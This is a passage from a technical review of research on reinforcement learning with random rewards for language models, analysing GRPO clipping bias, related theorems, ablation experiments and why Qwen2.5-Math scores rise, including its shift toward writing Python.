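*Exploration vs Exploitation* gives a different, formal argument for the same conclusion, based on how much probability a token can gain. The paper says upper clipping "enforces" a ratio of at most 1 + ε, so a token's probability can increase by at most ε times its old value. At ε = 0.2, a token at 0.50 can gain 0.10, while a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. The paper infers that clipping can preferentially amplify likely tokens, because their probabilities can increase by more. It then disputes that clipping explains the test scores.

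The inequality compares absolute increases, but the relative cap is the same for every token. If both tokens grew by the full 20%, to 0.60 and 0.012, the first would still be 50 times as likely as the second. The cap also resets with each batch. A token growing by 20% per batch would go from 0.01 to above 0.50 in 22 batches, so the cap alone could not keep an unlikely token unlikely over 300 training steps.

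Clipping also does not enforce the cap, because a ratio can still exceed 1 + ε. The paper's analysis depends on this. It defines the effect of upper clipping with an indicator that equals 1 when the ratio exceeds 1 + ε, so if no ratio could exceed 1 + ε, that effect would always be zero.

A token's room to grow under the upper clipping threshold matters when updates keep pushing its probability up. With true rewards, an unlikely token that leads to correct answers repeatedly gets positive advantages, and the threshold slows its rise. DAPO raised the upper threshold to address this. Random rewards push the same token down as often as up, so there is no steady rise for the threshold to slow. The bias under random rewards depends on which gradients clipping leaves unopposed, and the argument about room to grow does not address that.

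Shao and colleagues also argue that likely tokens "face fewer penalties" because their intervals are wider. The interval runs from 0.68 to 1.02 for a token at 0.85 and from 0.016 to 0.024 for a token at 0.02. But the probability of the token at 0.85 also moves further for the same change in logit. The rate is π(1 − π), which is 0.128 at 0.85 and 0.020 at 0.02. The likelier token's interval is more than 40 times as wide, but only about 6.5 times as wide relative to that movement. For tokens at 0.02 and 0.002, the interval width and the movement both differ about tenfold, so neither token has a real advantage.

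### The heavy-head theorems

Park and colleagues turned the role of the head token into a formal assumption. Their heavy-head assumption requires that at every position s that the model visits, some token a* satisfies

π_old(a* | s) ≥ 1 − δ₀,

where δ₀ is a small number that depends on the two thresholds, the step size η, the largest possible advantage A_max and the vocabulary size V. From it they derive the sign of each threshold's effect on policy entropy.

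Theorem 2.6 is about plain policy-gradient steps. One update uses a single token sampled from the old policy, and the theorem then asks what clipping does to entropy at the next update. It sets δ₀ to the smallest of

ε_high/(1 + ε_high), ε_low/(1 + 2ηA_max ε_low) and u₀/(1 + 2ηA_max u₀), with u₀ = log 2 / (4 log(e(V − 1))).

Let H be the entropy at the position, and define Q(a) = π(a)(log π(a) + H). If the sampled token was a*, then under random rewards

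P(X)·( E[Q] − E[Q | X] ) ≥ 0 and P(Y)·( E[Q] − E[Q | Y] ) ≥ 0.

P(X) and P(Y) are the current probabilities of drawing a token from X and from Y. Up to positive factors, clip-low adds the left-hand quantity to the entropy and clip-high subtracts the right-hand one, so clip-low never lowers entropy and clip-high never raises it.

The proof has three steps.

1. The head token cannot leave its interval. The condition δ₀ ≤ ε_high/(1 + ε_high) is the ceiling of 1/(1 + ε_high) in another form, and the other conditions keep the head token above the lower threshold.
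2. X and Y can therefore contain only unlikely tokens. Each of these has a probability below e^(−H), which makes its Q negative or zero. The value e^(−H) is a dividing line: raising the logit of a token above it lowers entropy, and raising the logit of a token below it increases entropy. For probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the line is at 0.67.
3. The average of Q over all tokens is the covariance of π and log π. It cannot be negative, because the logarithm increases with π. Both differences in the theorem are then at least zero.

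Theorem 2.7 covers natural policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities directly instead of following the gradient in the logits. It replaces Q with the surprise −log π:

P(X)·( E[−log π | X] − H ) ≥ 0 and P(Y)·( E[−log π | Y] − H ) ≥ 0.

Here δ₀ is the smallest of ε_high/(1 + ε_high), u₀e^(−2ηA_max) and ε_low e^(−2ηA_max)/(1 − ε_low). After such a step on the head token, all the other tokens have the same ratio, so X and Y each contain either every token except the head or no tokens at all.

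Both theorems show that the two thresholds act in opposite directions, but neither shows which effect is larger. A net pull toward the head token also requires clip-high to act sooner and on more probability than clip-low. Theorem 2.7 is consistent with this. If the head token holds about 99% of the probability and ηA is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal chance, a negative advantage raises the other tokens' ratio to about 1.22, past the upper threshold. A positive advantage lowers it only to 0.82, which is still inside the interval.

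Theorem 2.6 is trivially true at ordinary step sizes, because X and Y are empty and both inequalities reduce to 0 ≥ 0. A plain gradient step on the head token hardly moves the logits. The head token's logit changes in proportion to the small probability outside it, and every other token's logit changes in proportion to its own small probability. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, u₀ is 0.0134, and ηA_max would have to exceed 8 before any token could cross a threshold. A step that large would raise a token's probability from 0.50 to above 0.999.

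Smaller steps can cause clipping when an unlikely token is sampled, because its logit then moves by almost the full ηA. The theorem excludes this case, which has probability at most δ₀. Its proof should still apply as long as the head token stays inside its interval and the other tokens' probabilities stay small, so the result seems to hold more widely than the theorem states.

### How often a head token exists

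Park and colleagues measured how many positions satisfy the assumption while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table gives the share of positions at which the most likely token has at least the stated probability.

| Training step | At least 0.70 | At least 0.90 | At least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| 120 | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| 240 | 96% | 91% | 84% |
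| 360 | 97% | 92% | 86% |

The shares of 78% and 92% in the middle column show that dominant tokens are common, but the theorems apply less often than that. With u₀ = 0.0134, they require the head token to have a probability of at least 0.987, so the last column better indicates how often they apply.

Larger models show the same pattern before any reinforcement learning. On five question sets, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct assigned one token a probability of at least 0.99 at 76% to 86% of positions, and Llama3-70B-Instruct did so at 50% to 70%. Llama models are less concentrated but still have a dominant token at most positions, so the assumption that such a token exists does not by itself distinguish the model that gained from random rewards from those that did not.

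The theorems also apply where the bias is weakest. If a position's head token has probability 0.99, all other tokens together have only 0.01, so the push on the head token cannot be much larger than 0.01μ. Positions without a dominant token are a minority, but they have far more probability outside the leading token for clipping to move.

### Positions without a head token

At these positions, the leading token can leave its own interval, and clipping then acts on it directly. Suppose that noise moves each of three logits up or down by the same amount s, independently, so that all eight combinations are equally likely. The average push on the likeliest token's logit at ε = 0.2 is then:

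| Old probabilities | s = 0.17 | s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | +0.013μ | +0.015μ |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | −0.023μ | +0.005μ |

The most likely token does not always gain. When its probability is 0.90, it gains in both columns. When its probability is 0.40, it loses at the smaller noise level, because some combinations raise it above 1.2 times its old probability but none lowers it below 0.8 times. At the slightly larger noise level it reaches both thresholds, and the average push is close to zero, although individual pushes range from −0.25μ to +0.21μ.

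The bias is more regular when there are only two tokens to choose from. If noise moves the difference between their logits up and down equally, the more likely token gains on average whenever clipping has any effect. Movement toward the less likely token crosses a threshold sooner and brings the probabilities closer to 0.5, where the same gradient on the ratio has more effect. This gain disappears only when the tokens start out equally likely.

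Shao and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the bias can amplify what a model "already strongly prefers". The word "strongly" is necessary, at least at the level of tokens, because if a behaviour depends on a token that is only slightly more likely than several others, the size of the noise determines whether the bias raises or lowers that token's probability.

Park and colleagues tested the extreme case of a policy with almost no preference among tokens. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B random weights, which made its next-token distribution close to uniform, and trained it on GSM8K with random rewards for 30 epochs. Clipping almost never occurred at ε = 0.2, so they narrowed both thresholds to 0.02. Entropy then varied by only about 0.00004 to 0.00006 over each run, whether they used both thresholds or switched either one off.

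The reason follows from the formula for a token inside its interval. The bias still lowers tokens in Y and raises tokens in X, but the offsetting push is spread over a huge vocabulary in which every token has a tiny π(h), so no single token receives much of it.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the role of the head token than it appears. Entropy is at its maximum when a distribution is uniform, so small changes in the probabilities barely affect it, with or without clipping. The narrower interval also removes much of the asymmetry between the thresholds, whose log distances differ by 2% at ε = 0.02 (0.0198 and 0.0202), compared with 22% at ε = 0.2. A pretrained model trained with ε = 0.02 would have been a better comparison.

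### A bandit with two equal arms

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested for this bias in a two-armed bandit, a learning problem that involves no language or reasoning. The policy repeatedly chooses between two actions, called arms, and receives a reward after each choice. Both arms had the same expected reward, but GRPO drifted toward whichever arm the initial policy was more likely to choose. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which uses no clipping, had no such tendency.

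A calculation with two tokens agrees with this. Suppose their old probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30, and ε = 0.2. The less likely token crosses its upper threshold when the logit difference moves 0.272 in its favour, and its lower threshold when the difference moves 0.305 the other way. If noise moves the difference by an amount between those two values, clipping can only push the policy back toward the likelier token. Moves of ±0.35 cross both thresholds, but the average push on the likelier token's logit is still +0.029μ.

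A policy can settle on the likelier arm without any bias, which is why the comparison with REINFORCE matters. If random updates eventually drive every run to a single arm, and each arm's average probability across runs stays constant, then 70% of runs will end on an arm that starts at 0.70. That would look like a preference. REINFORCE is subject to the same kind of randomness, so a difference between the two algorithms points to something specific to GRPO.

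The bias could have causes other than clipping. GRPO also divides advantages by their standard deviation and can make several updates on the same samples, and Oertell and colleagues name both normalisation and clipping as possible sources of bias. Normalisation is an unlikely cause if the rewards are coin flips, because the advantages then remain symmetric around zero. Reusing samples without clipping favoured the less likely token in the earlier example, which is the opposite of the bias seen here. Clipping is therefore the best candidate, but a GRPO run with only the clip removed would settle the question, as would a bandit whose arms start at a probability of 0.50 each. If clipping is the cause, neither test should show a preferred direction.

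The bias also arises more easily in the bandit than in a language model. Every sample comes from the same position, so each update directly changes the ratios used in the next one, without relying on the effects of updates on other prompts. The bandit is evidence for the direction of the bias, but not for its strength in a language model. In the same researchers' language-model runs, GRPO with random rewards raised accuracy under one random seed and lowered it under another.

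### Token probabilities during training

Shao and colleagues looked for this bias towards likely tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training with random rewards, they tracked the average probability that the current model assigned to the tokens in its own rollouts. The average rose over 300 steps with standard clipping, but stayed roughly constant when they disabled the clipping term in the loss.

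The average probability of sampled tokens rises as the policy concentrates on likely tokens. The policy samples token a with probability π(a), so the average at one position is the sum of the squared probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, this is 0.815. If the most likely token rises to 0.95 and the others fall to 0.025 each, it becomes 0.904. A pull toward likely tokens would therefore produce a steady rise in this average.

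Average token probability could also rise because the model starts writing more predictable kinds of text, since the average covers whatever it generates at each stage. In the run with clipping, the share of answers containing Python code also increased, and code may have more predictable tokens than prose. The average could then rise even if the model's distribution at any given position had not changed. Shao and colleagues suggest that token probability and the share of code rise together, but their measurement does not show which rose first.

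Measuring probabilities on a fixed set of texts throughout training would separate the two explanations. Park and colleagues used fixed texts in their AdamW test, but with true rewards. For random rewards, the evidence from Qwen2.5-Math-7B is consistent with the predicted direction but does not isolate the effect. That evidence also depends on a comparison with unclipped training, whose results varied widely between random seeds.

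## Experiments that remove clipping

If clipping bias caused the gains from random rewards, training without clipping should remove them. Experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B have produced conflicting results. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, found no gain on average without clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* found that unclipped runs often improved and that clipped runs could get worse. Both papers passed peer review for 2026 machine-learning conferences, *Spurious Rewards* at ICML and *Exploration vs Exploitation* at ICLR.

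### Three ways to remove clipping

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways:

1. They deleted the clip from the loss and changed nothing else.
2. They enlarged the minibatch from 128 rollouts to 1,024, which is the whole batch.
3. They shrank the batch from 64 prompts to 8. At 16 rollouts per prompt, that makes 128 rollouts, or exactly one minibatch.

Enlarging the minibatch or shrinking the batch until the two are the same size leaves the clip in the code, but training then makes only one update per batch, so the clip never takes effect.

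These changes also affect how much training takes place. The table assumes that one training step is one batch.

| Setting | Rollouts per batch | Rollouts per update | Updates per batch | Updates in 650 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with clipping | 1,024 | 128 | 8 | 5,200 |
| Clip deleted | 1,024 | 128 | 8 | 5,200 |
| Larger minibatch | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 650 |
| Smaller batch | 128 | 128 | 1 | 650 |

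Over about 650 steps, the clipped run gained roughly 21 points on MATH-500 and wrote Python code in more of its answers. None of the three unclipped runs did the same.

The runs with a single update per batch are weaker evidence than they look, because their 650 updates equal only 81 steps of the standard run, which was still improving at step 150, after 1,200 updates. However, the difference in updates probably cannot explain the whole result. Shao and colleagues saw significant improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B within the first 50 standard steps, or 400 updates, so a single-update run of 650 steps should have shown part of the gain if only the number of updates mattered.

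These single-update runs also contain less noise. With random rewards and no clipping, the parameters follow a random walk, and their typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of updates. One eighth as many updates of the same size would cover about 35% of the distance. The larger minibatch also averages the noise over eight times as many rollouts, so with plain gradient steps the distance would fall to about 13%. An Adam-type optimiser would undo most of this second reduction by rescaling the gradients. With either optimiser, we would expect single-update runs to be steadier even if clipping had no effect on accuracy.

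A single update rules out clipping only if the software computes the old and new probabilities identically. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on using random rewards to probe what a model can do, states this condition explicitly. In practice, one program often generates the rollouts and another trains the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) therefore disabled the clip even in its single-update runs. The gains remained, but the paper rewarded answers for format and length, so it did not test whether random rewards work without clipping.

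Deleting the clip is the best of the three controls because it leaves the number of updates and the minibatch size unchanged. But clipping also removes some of the largest gradients, so deleting it increases noise as well as removing the clipping bias.

### Variation between seeds

Shao and colleagues repeated the four settings with several random seeds, this time for 200 steps. On average, the clipped runs improved and the unclipped runs did not. They plotted the results as curves but did not state the number of seeds or a final accuracy for each in the text.

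The unclipped settings differed greatly in stability, which the averages do not show. Accuracy in the single-update runs stayed within a steady range, while the runs with the clip deleted varied widely, and some of them settled at high accuracy. The single-update runs had made only 200 updates by the end, as many as the standard run makes in 25 steps, so their stability is weak evidence about the effect of clipping.

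Shao and colleagues suggest that groups of 16 rollouts produce very noisy gradients, and that unclipped training can accidentally reinforce a useful way of reasoning. They leave the exact mechanism open.

A simple model shows how an undirected walk could appear to settle. Suppose the language model makes one choice per answer, writing code with probability p and prose otherwise. With advantages of +1 and −1 and no clipping, the gradient on the logit of this choice averages zero, and its variance is proportional to p(1 − p). The product is 0.23 at p = 0.65, close to where Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts, and 0.05 at p = 0.95. A run that happens to reach either 95% or 5% code therefore moves much more slowly from then on.

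Even without clipping, slower movement near the extremes could partly explain why accuracy stays high once it has risen. Adam weakens the effect by enlarging small gradients, and a real model makes thousands of choices per answer. Still, the example shows that a plateau at high accuracy does not prove that something pushed the model there.

### Algorithms with and without a clip

Oertell and colleagues compared two algorithms that use clipping, PPO and GRPO, with two that do not, RLOO and REBEL. They tested all four on Qwen2.5-Math-7B using MATH, a dataset of competition problems.

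RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. In a group of k answers, the advantage is

r_i − (mean of the other k − 1 rewards) = k/(k − 1) · (r_i − mean of all k rewards).

RLOO's advantage is GRPO's advantage before the division by the standard deviation, up to a constant factor. RLOO has no clip, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the true policy gradient.

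REBEL compares pairs of answers to the same prompt. It measures the change in each answer's log-probability since the last round. It then fits the difference between the two changes, divided by a step size, to the difference between the answers' rewards. With random rewards, the reward difference averages zero, so the best fit on average leaves the policy unchanged.

Under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL. Both algorithms raised accuracy under true rewards, so they could train the model. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised it on one seed and lowered it on another.

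Oertell and colleagues attribute these movements to heuristics such as clipping and normalisation. PPO does not divide by a group's standard deviation, so that division is unlikely to be the only cause. PPO also differs in using a learned value function, whose errors can affect the advantages, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of clipping.

The GRPO seeds are hard to reconcile with the clipping explanation. If clipping consistently pushes the model toward code, and code makes it more accurate, both seeds should have improved, but at least one did not. The bias could still exist, as it seems to in the same researchers' bandit experiment, but something else outweighed it in that language-model run.

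The flat RLOO and REBEL curves also need careful interpretation. Oertell and colleagues point out that an unbiased algorithm should give a flat curve when averaged over seeds, though it can still move up or down in a single run. Updates from true rewards push in a consistent direction, so they add up even when each is small, whereas updates from random rewards mostly cancel. The success of RLOO and REBEL with true rewards therefore does not show that they were subject to as much noise as GRPO.

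### Gains without clipping

*Exploration vs Exploitation* tries to replicate the main settings of Shao and colleagues, including the model, training problems, coin-flip rewards, clipping threshold and learning rate. It reports several training runs with clipping and several without, using the open-source framework verl. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and could decline with it.

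They then tightened the clip to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each threshold. Some runs failed to improve. The successful ones reached about 70% regardless of the threshold, and their results varied less when the clip was tighter.

Tighter clipping is a useful test because more tokens fall outside a narrower interval. If clipping bias were driving the gains, we might expect tighter clipping to produce them more reliably or faster. This prediction is inexact because narrowing the interval also makes the two thresholds more symmetric. Still, it is hard to see why strengthening the supposed cause would leave some runs with no gain.

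With groups of 8 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, most runs improved, but they varied more. The average positive advantage μ, which sets the strength of the bias, hardly changes (from 0.48 to 0.46), so the extra variation probably comes from noise.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are harder than those in DeepScaleR. With clipping, accuracy fluctuated over 20 epochs and showed little meaningful improvement. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse. Clipping made no obvious difference to accuracy on this dataset.

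R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, also improved when trained on random rewards without clipping. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply. The model improved with clipping as well.

The collapse shows that the clip also limits the growth of large ratios. The gradient of a ratio is R·∇log π, so for the same ∇log π, a token with R = 5 has a gradient five times as large as one with R = 1. Without the clip, a positive advantage keeps pushing such a ratio higher. *Exploration vs Exploitation* associates the collapse with a stronger model and longer rollouts. Its clipped runs of this model used a limit of 8,192 tokens.

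This model gained 11 points without clipping, so it did not need clipping to improve. But one run, which later collapsed, is not enough to determine how often that happens or whether clipping would have changed the average gain.

### The results side by side

The table leaves out the ablations whose rewards carried information.

| Experiment | Clipping | Runs and length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
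| Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR | On | One 650-step curve; several seeds for 200 steps | Gain of about 21 points; consistent gains across seeds |
| Same, clip deleted | Off | Same | No gain in the long run or on average; some seeds reach high accuracy |
| Same, larger minibatch | No effect | Same, with one eighth as many updates | Steady, no gain |
| Same, smaller batch | No effect | Same, with one eighth as many updates | Steady, no gain |
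| Oertell and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, PPO and GRPO | On | At least two GRPO seeds | Large changes; GRPO rises on one seed and falls on another |
| Same, RLOO and REBEL | None | Compared with the runs above | Flat |
| *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR | On, ε = 0.2 | Several | Can decline |
| Same, tighter clip | On, ε = 0.15 or 0.1 | Six at each threshold | Some fail; the others reach about 70% |
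| Same, clip removed | Off | Six | Often improves |
| Same team, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems | On and off | Several; 20 epochs with clipping | No consistent improvement either way |
| Same team, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Off | One example, past step 150 | 65.6% to 76.6% by step 100, then collapse |
| Same team, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | On | Six | Improves |

*Exploration vs Exploitation* also includes a chart of the average gain for each model. The chart uses unclipped runs for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but clipped runs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so it cannot show the effect of clipping and is doubtful evidence of differences between the models.

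The two main studies disagree even when clipping is on. With the same model, data and clipping threshold, Shao and colleagues saw consistent gains, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports declines. The studies also disagree about Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved slowly on MATH-500 in the first study and failed to match the larger model's gains in the second. Something other than the presence of clipping must therefore differ between the studies, even if it is only the random seeds.

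### Updates per batch

The number of updates per batch could explain the difference, because it determines how far ratios can move. Shao and colleagues made eight updates per batch. *Exploration vs Exploitation* gives a batch size of 128 without specifying the unit. If it means 128 prompts, each batch held 2,048 rollouts, twice as many as in the earlier study. Clipping occurred in its runs, so they almost certainly used more than one update per batch, but how far the new policy drifted from the old one could have been quite different.

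The effect of removing the clip also depends on whether the updates used fresh rollouts. The pseudocode in *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes several optimiser steps on the same minibatch, though the paper calls it an abstraction of real implementations. If the actual runs reused rollouts, removing the clip would not have made the expected gradient zero, because reuse creates its own drift. In the earlier two-token calculation, that drift favoured the unlikely token.

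*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves that, without sampling noise and for small enough steps, the expected clipped update leaves a policy unchanged if and only if the plain expected update does. This agrees with the earlier point that noise-free GRPO would never change the policy under random rewards. In the paper's numerical experiments, which used informative rewards, clipping affected 54% to 100% of samples early in training, yet every noise-free run ended at the same point as the plain update.

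Any difference between clipped and unclipped training on random rewards must therefore begin with noise in finite batches or with steps too large for the proof to cover. Batch size, learning rate and batch reuse change that noise, so the effect of clipping may well change with them. The proof leaves open the effect of reusing a finite batch.

### Prompts and answer format

*Exploration vs Exploitation* identifies the prompt as its only deliberate change from the setup of Shao and colleagues. According to its appendix, Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. This claim seems to be mistaken, because Shao and colleagues write that they used Qwen2.5-Math's official system prompt, and the version they print contains that instruction. The two prompts may still have differed in wording or placement, which matters for this model.

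Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with the official prompt and between 55.8% and 68.8% with four other prompts. The best of the four was a passage of Latin placeholder text. Changing the prompt could thus add 19.4 points, nearly as much as the 21.4 points from training on random rewards.

A different prompt can therefore change how much a model gains without changing its final accuracy. Adding 21.4 points to 49.4% gives 70.8%, close to the 70% that successful runs reached in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. A model starting at 63.2%, its score with one of the other prompts, would gain only about 7 points by reaching 70%, and could lose more if its accuracy fell. Shao and colleagues found that training with three of the prompts led to similar final accuracy.

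Answer format also affects the score. With the official prompt, the grading software could extract an answer from only 78.9% of the model's responses. If the other responses count as wrong, accuracy on those with an extractable answer was about 63%, and making every response readable at that accuracy would add 13 points. Random updates that happen to make the model box its answers more or less often could therefore change the score without changing the model's mathematical ability. Format does not explain all the differences between prompts, though. The prompt with the highest extraction rate, 93.1%, scored lower than the Latin text, which had a rate of 84.1%.

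The study by Oertell and colleagues differs in more ways. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they limited rollouts to 1,024 tokens, used a batch size of 64 instead of 128 and set the learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the value in the other two studies. The short limit could turn changes in response length into changes in accuracy, because a response that runs out of tokens is cut off before its final answer. The low learning rate should make large changes less likely, so the size of the changes under GRPO is surprising.

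### Frameworks and checkpoints

Training frameworks can differ in how they shuffle rollouts, average the loss over tokens and compute old probabilities. With random rewards, no clipping and fresh rollouts, the expected gradient is zero even if the generating program and the training program disagree slightly about probabilities, because the advantages remain independent of the text. Framework differences can still change the size of the noise and the number of clipped tokens. Running both studies' settings in one framework would show whether these effects matter.

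Choosing which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to evaluate can produce a gain from noise alone. If accuracy follows a random walk with no drift, and final scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, the average final change is zero, but the best score in each run averages about 8 points above the start. Shao and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by reporting accuracy at the final step, smoothed over ten steps. The R1-Distill-Llama-8B run, for example, would count as an 11-point success if evaluated at step 100 and as a failure if evaluated soon after step 150.

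Experiment length has a similar effect. A 200-step average covers only part of the clipped run's improvement, and an unclipped run that looks promising at that point may later collapse.

### Average gains and single runs

The clipping explanation predicts that clipped runs do better on average than unclipped runs, so an unclipped run can still improve by chance and a clipped run can still get worse. The unclipped successes in *Exploration vs Exploitation* therefore rule out the claim that random rewards work only with clipping, but not the claim that clipping helps.

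The same distinction applies to the 650-step comparison by Shao and colleagues, which shows one curve per setting. The three flat curves show only that those runs did not improve. The claim that there is no improvement on average is based on the 200-step experiments, which used several seeds. Some of those runs with the clip deleted did reach high accuracy.

Small samples make such averages uncertain. Suppose again that final accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds. With six clipped and six unclipped runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5.8 points. The true difference would have to be about 16 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. A bias of 5 or even 10 points could easily go undetected, or appear with the wrong sign.

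Zero change in accuracy is a flawed benchmark for unclipped runs. With a zero expected gradient, the first-order change in accuracy averages zero, but average accuracy can still change over many noisy updates because accuracy is not a linear function of the parameters. If most small disturbances to a model happened to improve it, noise alone would raise its average score.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may be such a model when it uses its official prompt. All four alternative prompts raised its accuracy, including the irrelevant one, although Shao and colleagues note that randomly chosen prompts do not always help. If disturbing the weights had a similar effect, unclipped training could produce an average gain without any bias. This is speculative, and it does not explain why Shao and colleagues found no such gain. But because it is possible, an average gain without clipping would not by itself establish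 that there is a hidden training signal.

### Later work and a better control

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists clipping, contamination of the test data and model strength as competing explanations. It concludes that the studies differ too much in their prompts, clipping and models to settle the dispute.

Experiments on other models often use other kinds of reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B for 50 steps on GSM8K with partly corrupted true rewards. It compared no clipping, PPO's clip, DAPO's unequal thresholds and a very tight clip. Its correction for the corrupted rewards helped in the first three settings at every noise level. Very tight clipping removed most of the benefit, and in the hardest case training did slightly worse with the correction than without it (33.13% against 34.36%). Clipping can therefore affect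 the outcome of a short run, but these rewards, unlike random ones, still contained information about which answers were right.

A more decisive experiment would keep the clip's limit on large gradients but remove its bias. One way is to drop the gradient of every token whose ratio is outside the interval, whether its advantage is positive or negative. Because this rule depends only on the ratio, the remaining advantages would still average zero with random rewards and fresh rollouts, and the expected gradient would be zero.

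A direct test of the bias would compare this symmetric clip with the standard one, using the same prompts, number of updates and final step in both sets of runs. If standard clipping still produced larger gains across many seeds, it would be hard to attribute the difference to stability. If both produced the same gains, the bias would not be necessary for those gains.

The compute required helps explain why the existing studies use few seeds. Shao and colleagues report that each run took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. Assuming the same spread of 10 points, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability would take about 16 runs per group. Two groups would need roughly 6,100 GPU-hours, and adding a third group without clipping would bring the total to about 9,200.

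## From likelier tokens to higher test scores

A pull toward likely tokens strengthens whatever a model already does most often, whether or not that leads to correct answers. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 40% of the time and gives three different wrong answers 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 concentrates the distribution and raises the correct answer to 53%. On a harder problem, where the correct answer starts at 20% and two wrong ones at 50% and 30%, the same operation cuts the correct answer to 11%.

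Clipping bias acts on tokens, not on finished answers, so to explain the gains from random rewards, we also have to identify the behaviour that the likely tokens lead to. Shao and colleagues point to writing Python, and other researchers point to recalling memorised test problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* rejects clipping as the cause and argues that random rewards help models that already answer correctly often enough.

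### The Python habit

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, and Shao and colleagues report that 60.9% of those answers are correct. For answers without code, they report 35.0% accuracy in a table and 28.0% in their introduction. Only the lower figure fits the model's overall score, because 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4.

If a share c of answers contains code, and accuracy is a with code and b without it, overall accuracy is c·a + (1 − c)·b, so a change in c alone can change the test score. The table applies this formula to the models that Shao and colleagues measured. The last column is calculated with a and b unchanged and every answer in the model's more common style.

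| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +11.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −1.7 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −0.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | 0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 0 |

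According to the table, only the two Qwen2.5-Math models should gain accuracy under random rewards. Both OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat in the experiments, as predicted. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did worse than predicted, and its accuracy eventually fell when *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment. The Python habit should not lower accuracy in a model that lacks it, but many random updates can damage a model even without any bias.

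Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is harder to explain. It has the most to gain from writing more code, yet Shao and colleagues saw it improve only after 100 steps of random rewards, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* found no comparable gain. This may be because clipping's pull toward the likelier of two options disappears as their probabilities become equal, and this model's split is nearly even, at 54 to 46.

Random rewards eventually raised the code share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to as much as 95.6%. If a and b had stayed fixed, that share would give an accuracy of 59.5%, a gain of 10 points. The measured gain was 21.4 points, so about half of it must come from better answers within a style.

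### Which answers improved

Shao and colleagues also sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before training and after 150 steps. In their chart for random rewards, three of the four group sizes are misprints, but the totals for each style determine the correct ones. Combined with the accuracy figures, they give these counts:

| Style before and after | Problems | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
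|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code both times | 268 | 164 | 155 | −9 |
| Code, then prose | 57 | 34 | 41 | +7 |
| Prose, then code | 142 | 34 | 98 | +64 |
| Prose both times | 33 | 15 | 31 | +16 |
| All | 500 | 247 | 325 | +78 |

Under random rewards, problems that switched from prose to code account for 64 of the 78 additional correct answers, or 82%. The average across all the rewards that Shao and colleagues tested on this model is 58%. The switch therefore contributes a larger share of the gain under random rewards than under most others.

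But by step 150, code was no longer the more accurate style. Answers with code were correct 61.7% of the time, almost the same as before training, while the accuracy of prose answers had risen from 28% to 80%. Some of that rise may be because the 90 problems the model answered in prose at step 150 were easier. That cannot explain all of it, because on the 33 problems answered in prose both before training and at step 150, the number of correct answers rose from 15 to 31.

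Switching to Python may help partly because it avoids repetition, a failure unrelated to mathematics that may have spoiled many of the original prose answers. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama and OLMo2 models do, and that answers with code often avoid the problem. When they trained the models with a reward for any answer in which no string appeared more than ten times, the Qwen2.5-Math models improved, while the others changed little or got worse.

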